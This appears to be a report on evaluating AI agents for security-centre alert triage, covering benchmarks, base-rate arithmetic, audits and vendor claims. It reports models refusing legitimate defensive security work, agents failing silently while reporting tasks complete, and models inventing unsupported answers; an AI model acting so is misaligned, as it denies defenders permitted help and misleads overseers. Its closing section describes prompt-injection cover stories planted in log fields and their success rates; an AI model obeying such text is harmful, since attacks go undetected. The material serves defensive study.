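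Some misses would harm an investigation more than others. A few questions ask for details that a centre could often do without, such as the victim's operating system. Failing to identify how the intruder planned to get back in would be much worse.

The models failed for several reasons. Llama 3.1 8B mostly repeated the same commands until it ran out of turns. GPT-4o often gave up after four or five failed attempts, many of them with faulty commands. The most common cause for o3-mini was shallow investigation. When asked which address had scanned a network, for example, weaker models picked the one with the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for an address that had tried many different ports. Making up an answer without evidence was among the top three causes of failure for o3-mini and the two smaller Llama models.

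GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rarely gave up. Most of their failures were confident wrong answers, about 77% for GPT-5 and 63% for Claude. An analyst can see that work remains when a model gives up, but a confident wrong answer looks just like a correct one. The models' main problems were faulty commands and questions that depended on an earlier failure.

There is less evidence on consistency. The researchers ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Scores varied little in most categories, though GPT-4o's varied more on the harder tasks, where one bad command could change everything after it. Three runs are too few to find rare failures. A mistake that happens in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of not appearing in any of the three.

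Eilertsen and colleagues give a better idea of how much a model's answers vary, because they ran their models 100 times on identical logs. Qwen3 30B called the same attack malicious 95 times, benign three times and uncertain twice. On logs of harmless activity, Gemma 3 answered "benign" 52 times and "uncertain" 48 times. These are small, older models, and a current one may be more consistent.

SIABench's questions also give the agent hints that a real alert would not. Attempts to remove these hints had mixed effects. When GPT-4o-mini was asked which address was responsible for a port scan, it named the wrong machine. When it was asked whether there was any evidence of a scan, and if so from where, it checked the ports and answered correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse without the hint. It found a web address when the question mentioned a PHP file, but when the question mentioned only "a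 file", it searched for programs and archives and found nothing. Asking the questions one at a time also helps. GPT-5's score on network incidents fell from 88.4% to 74.7% when it got them all at once.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the searching to the model. It uses a database of 57 log tables from a controlled environment in Microsoft's cloud, with related evidence linked into a graph by expert-written detection logic. A language model wrote 7,542 questions, each of which starts from one point on the graph and has another point as its answer. An agent may have to follow several links through different tables to get from, say, an address to the account behind it. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that GPT-5 led with an average reward of 56.2% at its high reasoning setting. That score is now out of date, and it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's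 80.7% on SIABench.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) involves no searching. It uses multiple-choice questions about threat reports and about the output of a sandbox, a sealed environment where analysts run malware to see what it does. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes the two ways of scoring the test. Exact match gives credit only for choosing all of the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are correct, chosen or both. If A, C and D are correct and the model picks A and C, it scores zero on exact match and two-thirds on Jaccard.

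*OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises this format because the model never has to extract evidence from raw telemetry. The criticism is fair, but the test can still be useful for screening, because a model that can't interpret a sandbox report is unlikely to do better when it also has to find the evidence.

### Alerts with the evidence supplied

SIABench also has 135 triage cases. In each one, the model gets an alert from a network detection tool, along with a recording of the traffic, and decides whether the alert is real. The researchers ran four models on two sets of cases, which are combined here.

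| Model | Attack alerts caught, of 55 | Harmless alerts wrongly called attacks, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 34 |

The top two models' results are excellent, but 41% of the alerts in the test come from attacks, far more than in a real centre. In the earlier example of a centre with 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from attacks, Claude's error rate on harmless alerts would produce about 87 false alarms a day. GPT-5 made no such errors in 80 cases, but that is too few to rule out a true rate as high as 3.7%, which would mean 36 false alarms a day.

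Models look less capable on AuditBench, which uses a different kind of evidence. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2025 the detailed logs that operating systems keep of programs, files and connections. The test has 51 scenarios, some recorded for the study and others taken from a large public dataset. The models read the logs in chunks because the logs are long.

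On the triage task with the public data, all five models recognised all five attacks but also flagged harmless activity. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 8% of the harmless chunks of data, Llama 4 Maverick 17%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80%.

The perfect catch rate is less impressive than it looks, because a model gets credit for an attack if it flags any chunk of that scenario. The attack scenarios in this set have between three and seven chunks, so a model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch even the shortest one 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's five out of five is therefore almost no evidence of skill, while GPT-5's is some evidence.

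The models did worse at following an attacker from one machine to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash found seven of the 19 such movements in the public data, and GPT-5 found one. The models were better at spotting stolen data leaving a machine, and GPT-5 found both cases with no false alarms.

The models in AuditBench tend to raise too many false alarms, while the agents in ALERT-BENCH dismissed too many attacks. One plausible reason is that AuditBench gives the model plenty of activity to examine, some of which is bound to look odd, whereas an agent whose searches fail finds nothing to flag. Anand and colleagues conclude from the models' explanations that unusual names and high volumes of activity set off many of the false alarms. But the two tests also use different models and prompts, so this explanation of the difference is only a guess.

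These rankings are a poor basis for choosing a model for a centre. Changes to the prompt or the log format helped some models and hurt others, and the smaller models sometimes beat the larger ones. Anand and colleagues caution against using the test for head-to-head comparisons.

### Raw logs and no alert

Models score much lower on threat hunting. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, each containing a replayed attack. The models wrote their own database queries and had to flag the exact time of every malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average, and no model found them all in any run.

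To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every attack tactic (a stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords). Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for five of the 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* gives Claude Opus 4.6 an average success rate of 46%. This appears to be an average across tactics, which can be much higher than the share of all events found because a tactic with a handful of events counts as much as one with thousands. For example, a model that finds three of the four events for one tactic and 10 of the 1,000 for another averages 38% by tactic but has found only 1.3% of the events.

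The 3.8% figure probably understates how well the models would do in practice. An analyst doesn't need the time of every malicious event to spot an intruder, and a few correct flags may be enough to start an investigation. The correct answers also come from Sigma rules, a public format for detection rules, so a centre that ran those rules on the same logs would presumably find most of these events without a model. Missing whole tactics is harder to excuse. Simbian, the company behind the test, sells AI agents for threat hunting and other security work, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models aren't enough on their own.

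*OrgForge-IT* tests models on a slower task, finding employees who misuse their own access. Models read 51 days of invented company telemetry through a sliding seven-day window. The clues are scattered through ordinary behaviour, and models are given no answer options.

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could use alerts and find what the alerts had missed. They staged attacks on ten cloud servers and gave 23 models a copy of each server's disk, its alerts and the results of security scans. The models had to report what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage. Three other language models marked the reports against 280 checkpoints that security experts had written.

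Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers. The models were reliable on problems that had raised an alert but much weaker on those that had not. On average they detected 75.4% of what the test calls intrusion entities but only 58.8% of persistence mechanisms, which are the changes an intruder makes to keep access.

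Every model scored lower on repair plans than on detection, by 34.7 points in GPT-5.5's case. The models usually proposed the obvious first fix and left out much of the remaining repair work. For the Manchester employee, that might mean resetting the password but leaving the intruder's mail rule in place.

All of these tests date from July 2026 or earlier, and the scores for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are best read as a record of older models. SecRespond's scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are a better guide to recent models, although newer ones have come out since. Canale's Gemini 4 study, described above, tested a later model on a different task. Scores have been rising quickly. GPT-4o fully solved three SIABench incidents and Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved eight, so none of these figures should be treated as an upper limit.

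### Refusals and weaker substitutes

A model can also fail because its safeguards treat defensive questions as attacks, since defenders have to ask about malware and break-ins in much the same words as attackers do. In SIABench, GPT-5 flagged the defensive questions as policy violations, and the researchers obtained its scores only after overriding this behaviour. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* gives no refusal rate, but a centre that left GPT-5's safeguards on might have got less from it than the 80.7% suggests.

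Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers that were too vague to use as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

The rate depended heavily on the task:

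- 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses in a machine
- 34.3% for malware analysis
- 22.7% for vulnerability assessment
- 18.9% for incident response
- none for log analysis

On this evidence, refusals would affect first-line triage much less than deeper investigation. The models refused 30.5% of requests that used words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Stating that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals, which is a problem for agents because their standing instructions are likely to include such a statement.

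These three models date from 2024, and current rates could be much higher or lower, but the concern about agents still applies. A person notices a refusal and can do the job by hand, whereas Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. An agent that treated a refusal like an empty search result might even count it as a reason to dismiss the alert.

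Some newer safeguards pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a weaker one under the same name. The fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench and varied on other benchmarks. These figures can't be used to predict the rate in security operations, but a centre that pays for a leading model should find out which model answers its requests about malware.

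### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests contain little about the organisation under attack. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good analysis report. One of the resulting criteria was how well a report uses local context, such as what a machine is for and how the site operates. An analyst might know, for example, that the company opened a Singapore office last week. A model given only a network recording cannot learn this, so the tests may underrate an agent that has such information and overrate one that does not.

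Models may also have seen the answers in training, because SIABench's exercises and written solutions to them are public. To reduce this risk, the researchers reworded the scenarios, removed names and renamed files. They also tested models on network exercises released after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions in these newer exercises correctly, compared with 69% on SIABench's own network incidents, and GPT-4o answered 37%, compared with 51%. GPT-5 got 17 of 20 (85%) right on a separate, smaller set, close to its 88% on the original incidents.

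The researchers conclude that contamination had little influence, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. But the two larger drops could be due to some memorisation or to harder questions in the newer exercises, and the study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The triage cases also come from public datasets, one from 2017, and the researchers did no similar check with newer cases. The 98% score is therefore less reliable than the scores on incidents.

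Real evidence is often incomplete or contradictory. An employee's calendar may show a trip to Singapore while door records place them in the Manchester office. SIABench assumes that the files an investigation needs are intact and accessible. SecRespond is more realistic here, since its disks contain a lot of unrelated activity and traces that the attackers partly erased.

The attackers in these recordings cannot respond to the investigation. A real intruder who loses one account may switch to another, or delete logs while the agent is still reading them. AuditBench also excludes attacks designed to evade language models.

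Field studies could fill some of these gaps, but few exist. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from production use or work with practising analysts.

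## How can a centre measure an agent's accuracy on its own alerts?

The tests described so far can help a centre choose an agent, but they use attacks, logs and detection rules from elsewhere. A centre also needs to know how the agent does on its own alerts, which don't come labelled as real attacks or false alarms. It can count false alarms fairly easily because an analyst opens every escalated alert, but missed attacks are much harder to count.

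### Accuracy when attacks are rare

If a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and 10 of them come from real attacks (a base rate of 0.1%), a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.9% accurate but detect no attacks.

Suppose the centre instead installs an agent that catches 90% of attacks (its recall) and escalates 5% of harmless alerts (its false-alarm rate). The agent catches 9 of the 10 attacks and escalates about 500 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. Analysts therefore receive about 509 alerts, 9 of which are attacks, so precision is 1.8%. The agent's accuracy is 95%, lower than that of the program that does nothing.

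The same arithmetic applies to AIDA, the multi-agent design that did best on ALERT-BENCH. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, where 18% of alerts came from attacks, AIDA caught 96.9% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones (1.2%), so about 95% of its escalations were real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates at the example centre, AIDA would catch 9.7 attacks a day and raise 117 false alarms, so only about 8% of its escalations would be real.

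| | Attacks caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | (no escalations) |
| 90% recall, 5% false-alarm rate | 9 | 500 | 95.0% | 1.8% |
| AIDA's benchmark rates | 9.7 | 117 | 98.8% | 7.6% |

The 8% is a rough estimate because it is based on only twelve false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2%, which would put precision between about 5% and 13%. Another centre will also have different kinds of harmless alerts, which AIDA may classify more or less accurately.

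Stefan Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection systems as early as 2000. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. In the example, AIDA would have to escalate no more than about one in 1,000 harmless alerts for half of its escalations to be real.

An agent with low precision can still be useful. With AIDA, analysts would read about 13 alerts for each attack they found, compared with 1,000 if they read everything. At 15 minutes each, AIDA's 127 escalations would take four analysts a full shift, while all 10,000 alerts would take more than 300 analysts. That is an excellent result if the agent really does catch 97% of attacks, so the centre needs to check whether it does.

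### Missed attacks among thousands of dismissals

The agent with 90% recall dismisses about 9,500 alerts a day, and one of them is an attack. Nobody normally reopens a dismissed alert, so the centre discovers the attack later or not at all. If the agent's recall fell to 40%, analysts would receive about 504 alerts a day instead of 509, and would find four attacks among them instead of nine. They might assume that there had simply been fewer attacks that week.

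A centre can audit a random sample of dismissals, but it needs a very large sample to find rare misses. If one dismissal in 9,500 is a missed attack, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no misses is (1 − 1/9,500)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 28,500, or three times 9,500. The centre would therefore have to reopen three full days of dismissals for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, assuming the reviewer recognises the attack. At 15 minutes per dismissal, that is about four years of work for one person.

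Audits in practice are far smaller. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe quality control at Expel, a managed security provider whose analysts handled about 500 alerts a day. Expel drew 20 of them at random each day, following ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of manufactured goods. An inspector reviewed each one using a check sheet, and the day's batch failed if there were too many defects. Inspectors found, for example, that analysts were investigating Amazon cloud alerts inconsistently, so Expel automated those investigation steps.

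A sample of 20 is good at finding common faults like that one. If analysts mishandle 10% of alerts, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one mishandled alert. But in the example centre, a daily sample of 20 dismissals would find a missed attack only about once every 475 days. A different standard, ISO's *Acceptance sampling procedures by attributes* (2017), covers defects counted per million items, which fits better here because the example centre has about 105 misses per million dismissals. Even so, any random sampling plan would need a large sample to find misses that rare.

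A centre can improve its chance of finding misses by sampling some dismissals more heavily than others. Good candidates are alerts the agent dismissed after its searches found nothing, alerts it dismissed with low confidence, and dismissed alerts about administrators' accounts. If a tenth of the dismissals contained half of the misses, auditing only that tenth would cut the required sample from 28,500 to about 5,700. The centre should still audit a few of the rest, because its guess about where the misses are could be wrong.

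### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

A centre can save a lot of work by comparing the agent's verdicts with decisions that analysts make anyway. Elastic reported in August 2026 that the accuracy of the agents in its own SOC had risen from 60% to 92%. Elastic counts a verdict as correct when it matches the reason an analyst gives for closing the case.

At 60%, the agents had little to go on beyond the current alert and the logs they could search. Their summaries were wrong so often that analysts stopped reading them. Elastic kept the same model but gave it more background:

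- One agent now reads the detection rule's investigation guide, staff records that show whether the employee has just joined or is about to leave, and the past 30 days of closed cases from the same rule.
- A second follows the guide, runs searches and reaches a verdict.
- A third writes this up for the case file and for Slack.

For the Manchester employee, a past case might record that the sales team's VPN exits in Singapore, which could easily decide the matter.

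The rise is good evidence that this kind of background helps an agent predict how Elastic's analysts will close a case, and a switch to a better model can't explain the rise. The analysts also began to use the summaries, which saves them time.

But the measurement changed along with the agents. While analysts were ignoring the summaries, they closed cases more or less independently of the AI, so the 60% is a fairly clean comparison. By the time agreement reached 92%, analysts were reading the verdict first, checking the summary and closing the case. Some of them will have over-relied on the AI, accepting verdicts they would have disputed after a fresh look. If agents and analysts would agree 85% of the time when working separately, and analysts accepted the verdict unchecked in half of all cases, measured agreement would be 92.5%. The real effect at Elastic could be much smaller, but the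 92% figure doesn't separate independent agreement from over-reliance.

Elastic then added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button to its Slack messages. One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, adds the tags and closes it. Disagreeing presumably takes longer. The button came after the other changes, so it may not have affected the original 92%, but it will affect any later figure measured the same way.

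Past closures can also increase agreement between the agent and the analyst when both are wrong. Elastic tells the first agent in its prompt that the analyst's closure reason "should be seen as the truth". If an analyst wrongly closes an attack as harmless, the agent will treat that closure as a reason to dismiss a similar alert later. The analyst may then see the agent's verdict and agree with it.

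Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" for that rule would agree with careful analysts 96% of the time but get the other two alerts wrong.

The 92% agreement rate also doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. In the example centre, 8% disagreement would be 800 alerts a day, and there are only 10 attacks to miss. Elastic's agents may well have high recall, but they could miss most of those attacks and still reach 92% agreement.

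Musquez, the Elastic engineer who described this system, explains in a follow-up how the company decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own, and breaks accuracy down by confidence level. The breakdown is more useful than one overall figure, since a centre would normally automate only the verdicts with the highest confidence. But when the agent closes a case on its own, there is no analyst's decision to compare with its verdict, so the case can't be included in the accuracy figure unless somebody audits it.

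Record-keeping can also make the comparison less reliable. According to Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026), Elastic's new AlertZero agents propose actions such as closing a false positive, and the system records approved actions as the analysts' own decisions. A centre that wants to measure accuracy against such records should also store what the agent proposed and whether the analyst saw the proposal before deciding.

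### How to read vendors' accuracy claims

Cisco uses "concordance" for how often an agent's verdict matches an analyst's, and distinguishes it from precision, recall and missed threats. Many accuracy figures that vendors advertise actually measure concordance.

CrowdStrike (2025) claims over 98% accuracy for its triage agent, which a footnote defines as the share of decisions that match those of its own expert team. That team also uses the agent in its daily work, so unless the experts judged the test cases without seeing the agent's verdicts, the figure has the same weakness as Elastic's. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* similarly reports a 95% match with top analysts at the managed provider eSentire over 1,000 investigations.

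Large samples don't solve the problem. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026) reports on 138,475 alerts from 124 days of customer trials. The agent and the analysts disagreed on the remaining 0.3%, or about 415 alerts. Successful attacks can be far fewer than that, as at the Illinois centre described earlier, which recorded eleven in data spanning 2018 to 2022. The 415 disagreements could therefore include every serious attack in the trials, or none.

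Some centres label only the alerts that their agents escalate. In *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino describe 17 agents that triage low-severity alerts at the data company Databricks. The agents have handled over 18,000 alerts and escalated 3.2% of them, or nearly 600. Analysts judge each escalated alert, and Databricks uses their verdicts to tune the agents. The company plans to have analysts review the other 17,000 or so. Until they do, it can measure the agents' precision but not their recall.

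This also biases the tuning, because analysts correct the agents for escalating harmless alerts but never for dismissing attacks. Every correction therefore pushes the agents towards dismissing more. Databricks had good reason to push that way at first, because an early version escalated half of all alerts. But a centre can't tell from a low escalation rate whether the tuning has gone too far. In ALERT-BENCH, the strategy that sent analysts the fewest alerts (8.5%) also missed 54% of the attack alerts.

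Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in May 2026 that false positives in its own SOC had fallen from about one in three alerts to 7% since Claude began triaging them. This "false-positive rate" seems to be the share of alerts reaching analysts that turn out to be harmless, so it measures precision. An agent could achieve a low rate by escalating only the most obvious attacks and missing the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that "accuracy is harder to quantify than speed" and says it is still working out how often Claude catches something analysts would have missed, and vice versa.

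Claims about dismissed alerts can be the most misleading. Direct-Prompt, the best of the five simple strategies in ALERT-BENCH, missed 40% of attack alerts. Yet at the example centre's base rate, a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.96% of the alerts closed by an agent using this strategy were harmless. So a buyer should ask how many real attacks the test contained and how many of them the agent dismissed. The buyer should also ask who decided which alerts were attacks, and whether they had seen the agent's verdict.

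### Hiding the verdict from analysts

Many of these problems arise because analysts see the agent's answer before they give their own. In silent parallel running, the agent triages every alert and writes its verdicts to a log that the analysts can't open, while they work as before. After a few weeks, the centre compares the two sets of decisions, and a senior analyst investigates the cases where they differ. This costs little, but it provides no comparison for alerts that the analysts don't investigate.

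Parallel running can also give an estimate of the attacks that both sides missed, with a method ecologists use to count wild animals. Suppose that in 30 days the analysts find 240 attack alerts, the agent finds 270, and 216 are on both lists. The agent found 216 of the analysts' 240, or 90%. If it is equally good at finding the attacks that the analysts missed, its 270 are about 90% of the total, so there were about 300 attack alerts. The two lists together contain 294, which leaves about six that nobody found. The true number is probably higher, because the agent is more likely than average to miss a stealthy attack that the analysts also missed.

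Once the agent is live, the centre can keep hiding the agent's verdict in a random 5% of cases until the analyst has decided. If analysts agree with the agent 92% of the time when they see its verdict and 85% when they don't, the difference shows how much seeing the verdict influences them. Elastic could resolve most of the doubt about its own figure this way, though some alerts would take longer to close.

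In blind double review, two analysts judge the same alert without seeing the agent's verdict or each other's, and a third settles any disagreement. This gives a better standard for scoring the agent than one analyst's closure, and it shows how consistent the analysts are. That consistency affects how to interpret concordance figures. If two analysts each make independent mistakes on 5% of alerts, they will agree with each other about 90% of the time, and a perfect agent will agree with either of them only 95% of the time. A reported concordance of 98% would then suggest that the agent had influenced the analysts or had learned to copy their mistakes.

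Having two analysts each review 200 alerts takes 100 hours at 15 minutes per review, not counting the time to settle disagreements. It is also unlikely to find rare misses, since a random 200 of the example agent's dismissals would have about a 2% chance of including a missed attack. The centre would learn more by using those hours to review escalated alerts and the riskier dismissals.

### Seeded attacks

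The most direct way to measure recall is for the centre to stage attacks of its own and count how many the agent escalates. The centre knows the right answer in advance, so it doesn't have to search thousands of dismissals for a miss. Two seeds a day would produce 60 in a month and would barely change the workload of a centre with 10,000 daily alerts. (The same seeds can also keep analysts in practice.)

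Testing an agent with 60 seeded attacks gives a useful but imprecise estimate of its recall. If it catches 54 of them, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. In a centre with 10 attacks a day, that range corresponds to missing anywhere from two attacks a day to one every other day.

If the agent catches all 60, the centre still can't conclude that it never misses. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit for an event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials. With 95% confidence, its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 60 seeds that is 5%, so the agent might still miss one attack in 20. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take 300 seeds without a single miss. (The audit calculation above uses the same rule in reverse.)

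These calculations assume that the seeds resemble the attacks the centre will face, and that each seed is a separate test. Sixty variations on one web scan would be closer to a single test repeated 60 times. ALERT-BENCH has this weakness because it includes many web scans. A centre should spread its seeds over stolen accounts, malware, data theft and any other attacks that concern it, though this will give it only a rough figure for each type. It should also avoid giveaways such as a computer named "test".

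The centre can insert ready-made test alerts or stage the activity that should trigger them. Ready-made alerts test only the agent. Staged activity also tests the detection rules, so when a staged attack goes unnoticed, the centre has to check whether a rule failed to fire or the agent dismissed the alert.

Elastic does something similar to compare models, planting a synthetic intrusion in a live deployment of its software. In the intrusion, a legitimate-looking Bluetooth program loads a malicious file. The file has the fingerprint of a harmless test string that antivirus engines flag by design, so the correct answer never changes and nobody has to handle real malware. Each model works through 21 requests using the same agent, tools and data.

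Elastic removes the models' names before anyone scores the results, and it checks the record of searches as well as the final answer. A model that declares the file malicious without looking it up can score at most 6 out of 10. The same rule is sensible for a centre's own seeds, because an agent that guesses the right verdict may guess wrong on the next attack.

### Tracing incidents back

Whenever a centre confirms an attack, it can search its records for earlier alerts from the same intruder and check whether the agent dismissed any. This finds the most important misses in the centre's own environment, and investigators already do much of this work. Counting missed attacks as well as missed alerts is worthwhile, as in Canale's study.

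The drawback is that missed intrusions can take weeks or months to come to light. Binary Defense's *The Metric to Anchor Your Agentic SOC Evaluation On* cites figures from the incident-response firm Mandiant for dwell time, the number of days between an intruder first gaining access and somebody noticing. The median in 2025 was 14 days. It was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion itself, 25 when an outsider reported it, and 122 for espionage and for North Korean operatives working under cover as IT staff. A month with no known misses may therefore include some that nobody has found yet, and a centre that deletes its logs after 30 days will never be able to trace many of them.

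PCQuest, drawing on an interview with Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos, recommends reviewing completed investigations, especially in the first 90 to 180 days after an agent goes live. Sophos closes more than half of the cases in its managed service autonomously. A review after 90 days would leave time for most intrusions to surface, but not for most of the espionage cases.

Binary Defense suggests asking vendors for their customers' median dwell time before and after they installed the product. This is useful because dwell time also reflects attacks that no rule caught, while speed and closure rates cover only the alerts that fired. But a good product could appear to fail in a year like 2025, when the global median rose to 14 days from 11 in 2024, largely because of the espionage and IT-worker cases. A centre with three or four serious incidents a year also can't learn much from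 its own median.

### Retesting after changes

An accuracy figure describes one version of a system during one period, and it can go out of date quickly. The best evidence of this is *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, by Khanna, Nandan and colleagues at CrowdStrike (2026). They trained a model on eight weeks of alerts that analysts had labelled, then used the next two weeks to set a confidence threshold for closing alerts automatically. Analysts had said they would be comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed alerts were harmless. The system met that standard on the two weeks used to set the threshold. In the following week, 90.8% of the closed alerts were harmless, so wrong closures had risen from one in 50 to about one in 11.

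A simpler model, which gave a verdict without reasoning first, declined less, from 98.9% to 98.3%. But it closed only 22% of the harmless alerts in the final week, compared with 65% for the reasoning model. Khanna and colleagues conclude that such a system needs continued monitoring and periodic recalibration. The exact percentages won't apply to most centres, because about 60% of the alerts in a sample of this data were malicious, judging from the scores. Where attacks are rare, far fewer closures would be wrong, but the agent could still close the same share of malicious alerts.

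CrowdStrike's own summary of this research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, reports the 65% alongside 98% precision on a held-out test set. But 98% was the target, and actual precision on that test set was 90.8%. There were more than four times as many wrong closures as a buyer would expect from the summary alone.

Only the alerts changed in that study, but in a working centre the model changes too. AlertZero, for instance, lets customers choose between efficient, balanced and frontier models, so two centres with the same product may get different results. Elastic's comparison of models found that the ranking depends on the task, and a model that is excellent at open-ended threat hunting may be mediocre at carrying out a multi-step response. An upgrade that improves performance on one task could therefore make triage worse.

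New detection rules change the mix of alerts, and an agent that relies on past closures has none for a new rule. Editing the agent's prompt can also have a large effect on its accuracy, as the differences between strategies in ALERT-BENCH suggest.

Replaying the same seeds before and after a change makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the old version catches 54 of 60 seeds and the new one catches 48. If each version faced a different set of 60, a difference this large would occur about one time in eight even with no real change. If both faced the same 60, and the new version missed six that the old one caught but caught none that the old one missed, a result this one-sided would occur by chance only about one time in 32. The centre should run each version several times, since an agent's answers can vary between runs. It should also add new seeds regularly, because a team that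 keeps adjusting its prompts until the old ones pass will tune the agent to those 60 attacks rather than to attacks in general.

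## Can attackers mislead the agent?

Yes, because attackers write part of the evidence that an agent reads. When someone tries to log in, the log records whatever they typed as a user name. A web server records the page requested and the browser name sent with the request. Attackers also choose their file names, their command lines and the wording of their emails. They have much less control over other evidence. In the Manchester case, the intruder can choose the browser name and the title of a mail rule, but can't change the time of the employee's real login.

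Logs are an unusually easy way for attackers to reach a model, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) explain in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. The centre records hostile traffic anyway, so attackers need no extra step to deliver their text, and a single web request can carry both the attack and text meant to make it look harmless.

Practitioners know about the problem. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Their prepared list of risks left out attacks on the model, but participants kept raising them. Designers seem to have been slower to address the problem. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) surveyed earlier investigation systems and found none that treated log fields as a way to attack the agent. It analyses the danger but doesn't implement a defence.

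### Orders rarely work, but cover stories do

Prompt injection is text placed in data so that a model reading the data will treat the text as an instruction. The best-known kind is an instruction to ignore previous instructions. Pandey and Bhujang tested this and three other tricks on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. They added text to one field in each of 120 malicious log entries and asked the model to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

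Direct orders never got the model to classify an attack as harmless, so it could evidently recognise these attacks. A false claim to be from the security team got 68% of them classified as harmless. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by an official-looking verdict, worked on only 17% of classifications but corrupted 96% of summaries. Those summaries usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it benign, so a monitor that checks only for wrong labels would miss nearly all of them.

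Pandey and Bhujang also tried three defences, and report that the strongest cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But that average includes tricks that hardly ever work, and an attacker would pick the one that works best. The last column below averages the success rates of the most successful trick for each of the three tasks.

| Defence | Average over all tricks | Best trick for each task |
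|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17.3% | 43% |
| Marked fields and a filter for suspicious words | 13.2% | 26% |
| Marked fields and a fixed choice of answers | 11.8% | 30% |

The defences still help against an attacker who knows what works, but about three in ten attempts succeed even with the last defence in the table. The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much.

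Canale tested newer models. Fixed instructions again had almost no effect, changing one verdict by Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and none by Gemini 4. Canale then used a language model as an attacker that adapts. The model wrote text for fields that a real intruder controls, received only the verdict in response, and tried again.

Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any added text. With added text, the attacker got it to close 22% of the others on the first try and 56% within eight tries. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks without added text and 17% of the others after one try, and that rate was no higher after four tries. When ordinary code allowed closure only at high confidence and moderate risk, the attacker's final success rate fell from 56% to 30% for Flash-lite and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4.

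The successful texts were cover stories. One presented a debugging tool as approved for an urgent repair, and another cited a ticket number. Canale's prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but a cover story can mislead a model that treats it as data, because an honest engineer might write the same thing. Real attackers seldom see the model's verdict, although they may be able to guess it if their session stays open, and each failed try may send an analyst an alert. The first-try figures are therefore probably more realistic than the 56%.

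*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models, in tests using 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Splitting the attack text over several entries, so that a filter processes only fragments, still worked 76.4% of the time. The attacks had four goals, including hiding activity, leaking information and raising false alarms, so the 83.4% doesn't measure how often the models dismissed malicious activity.

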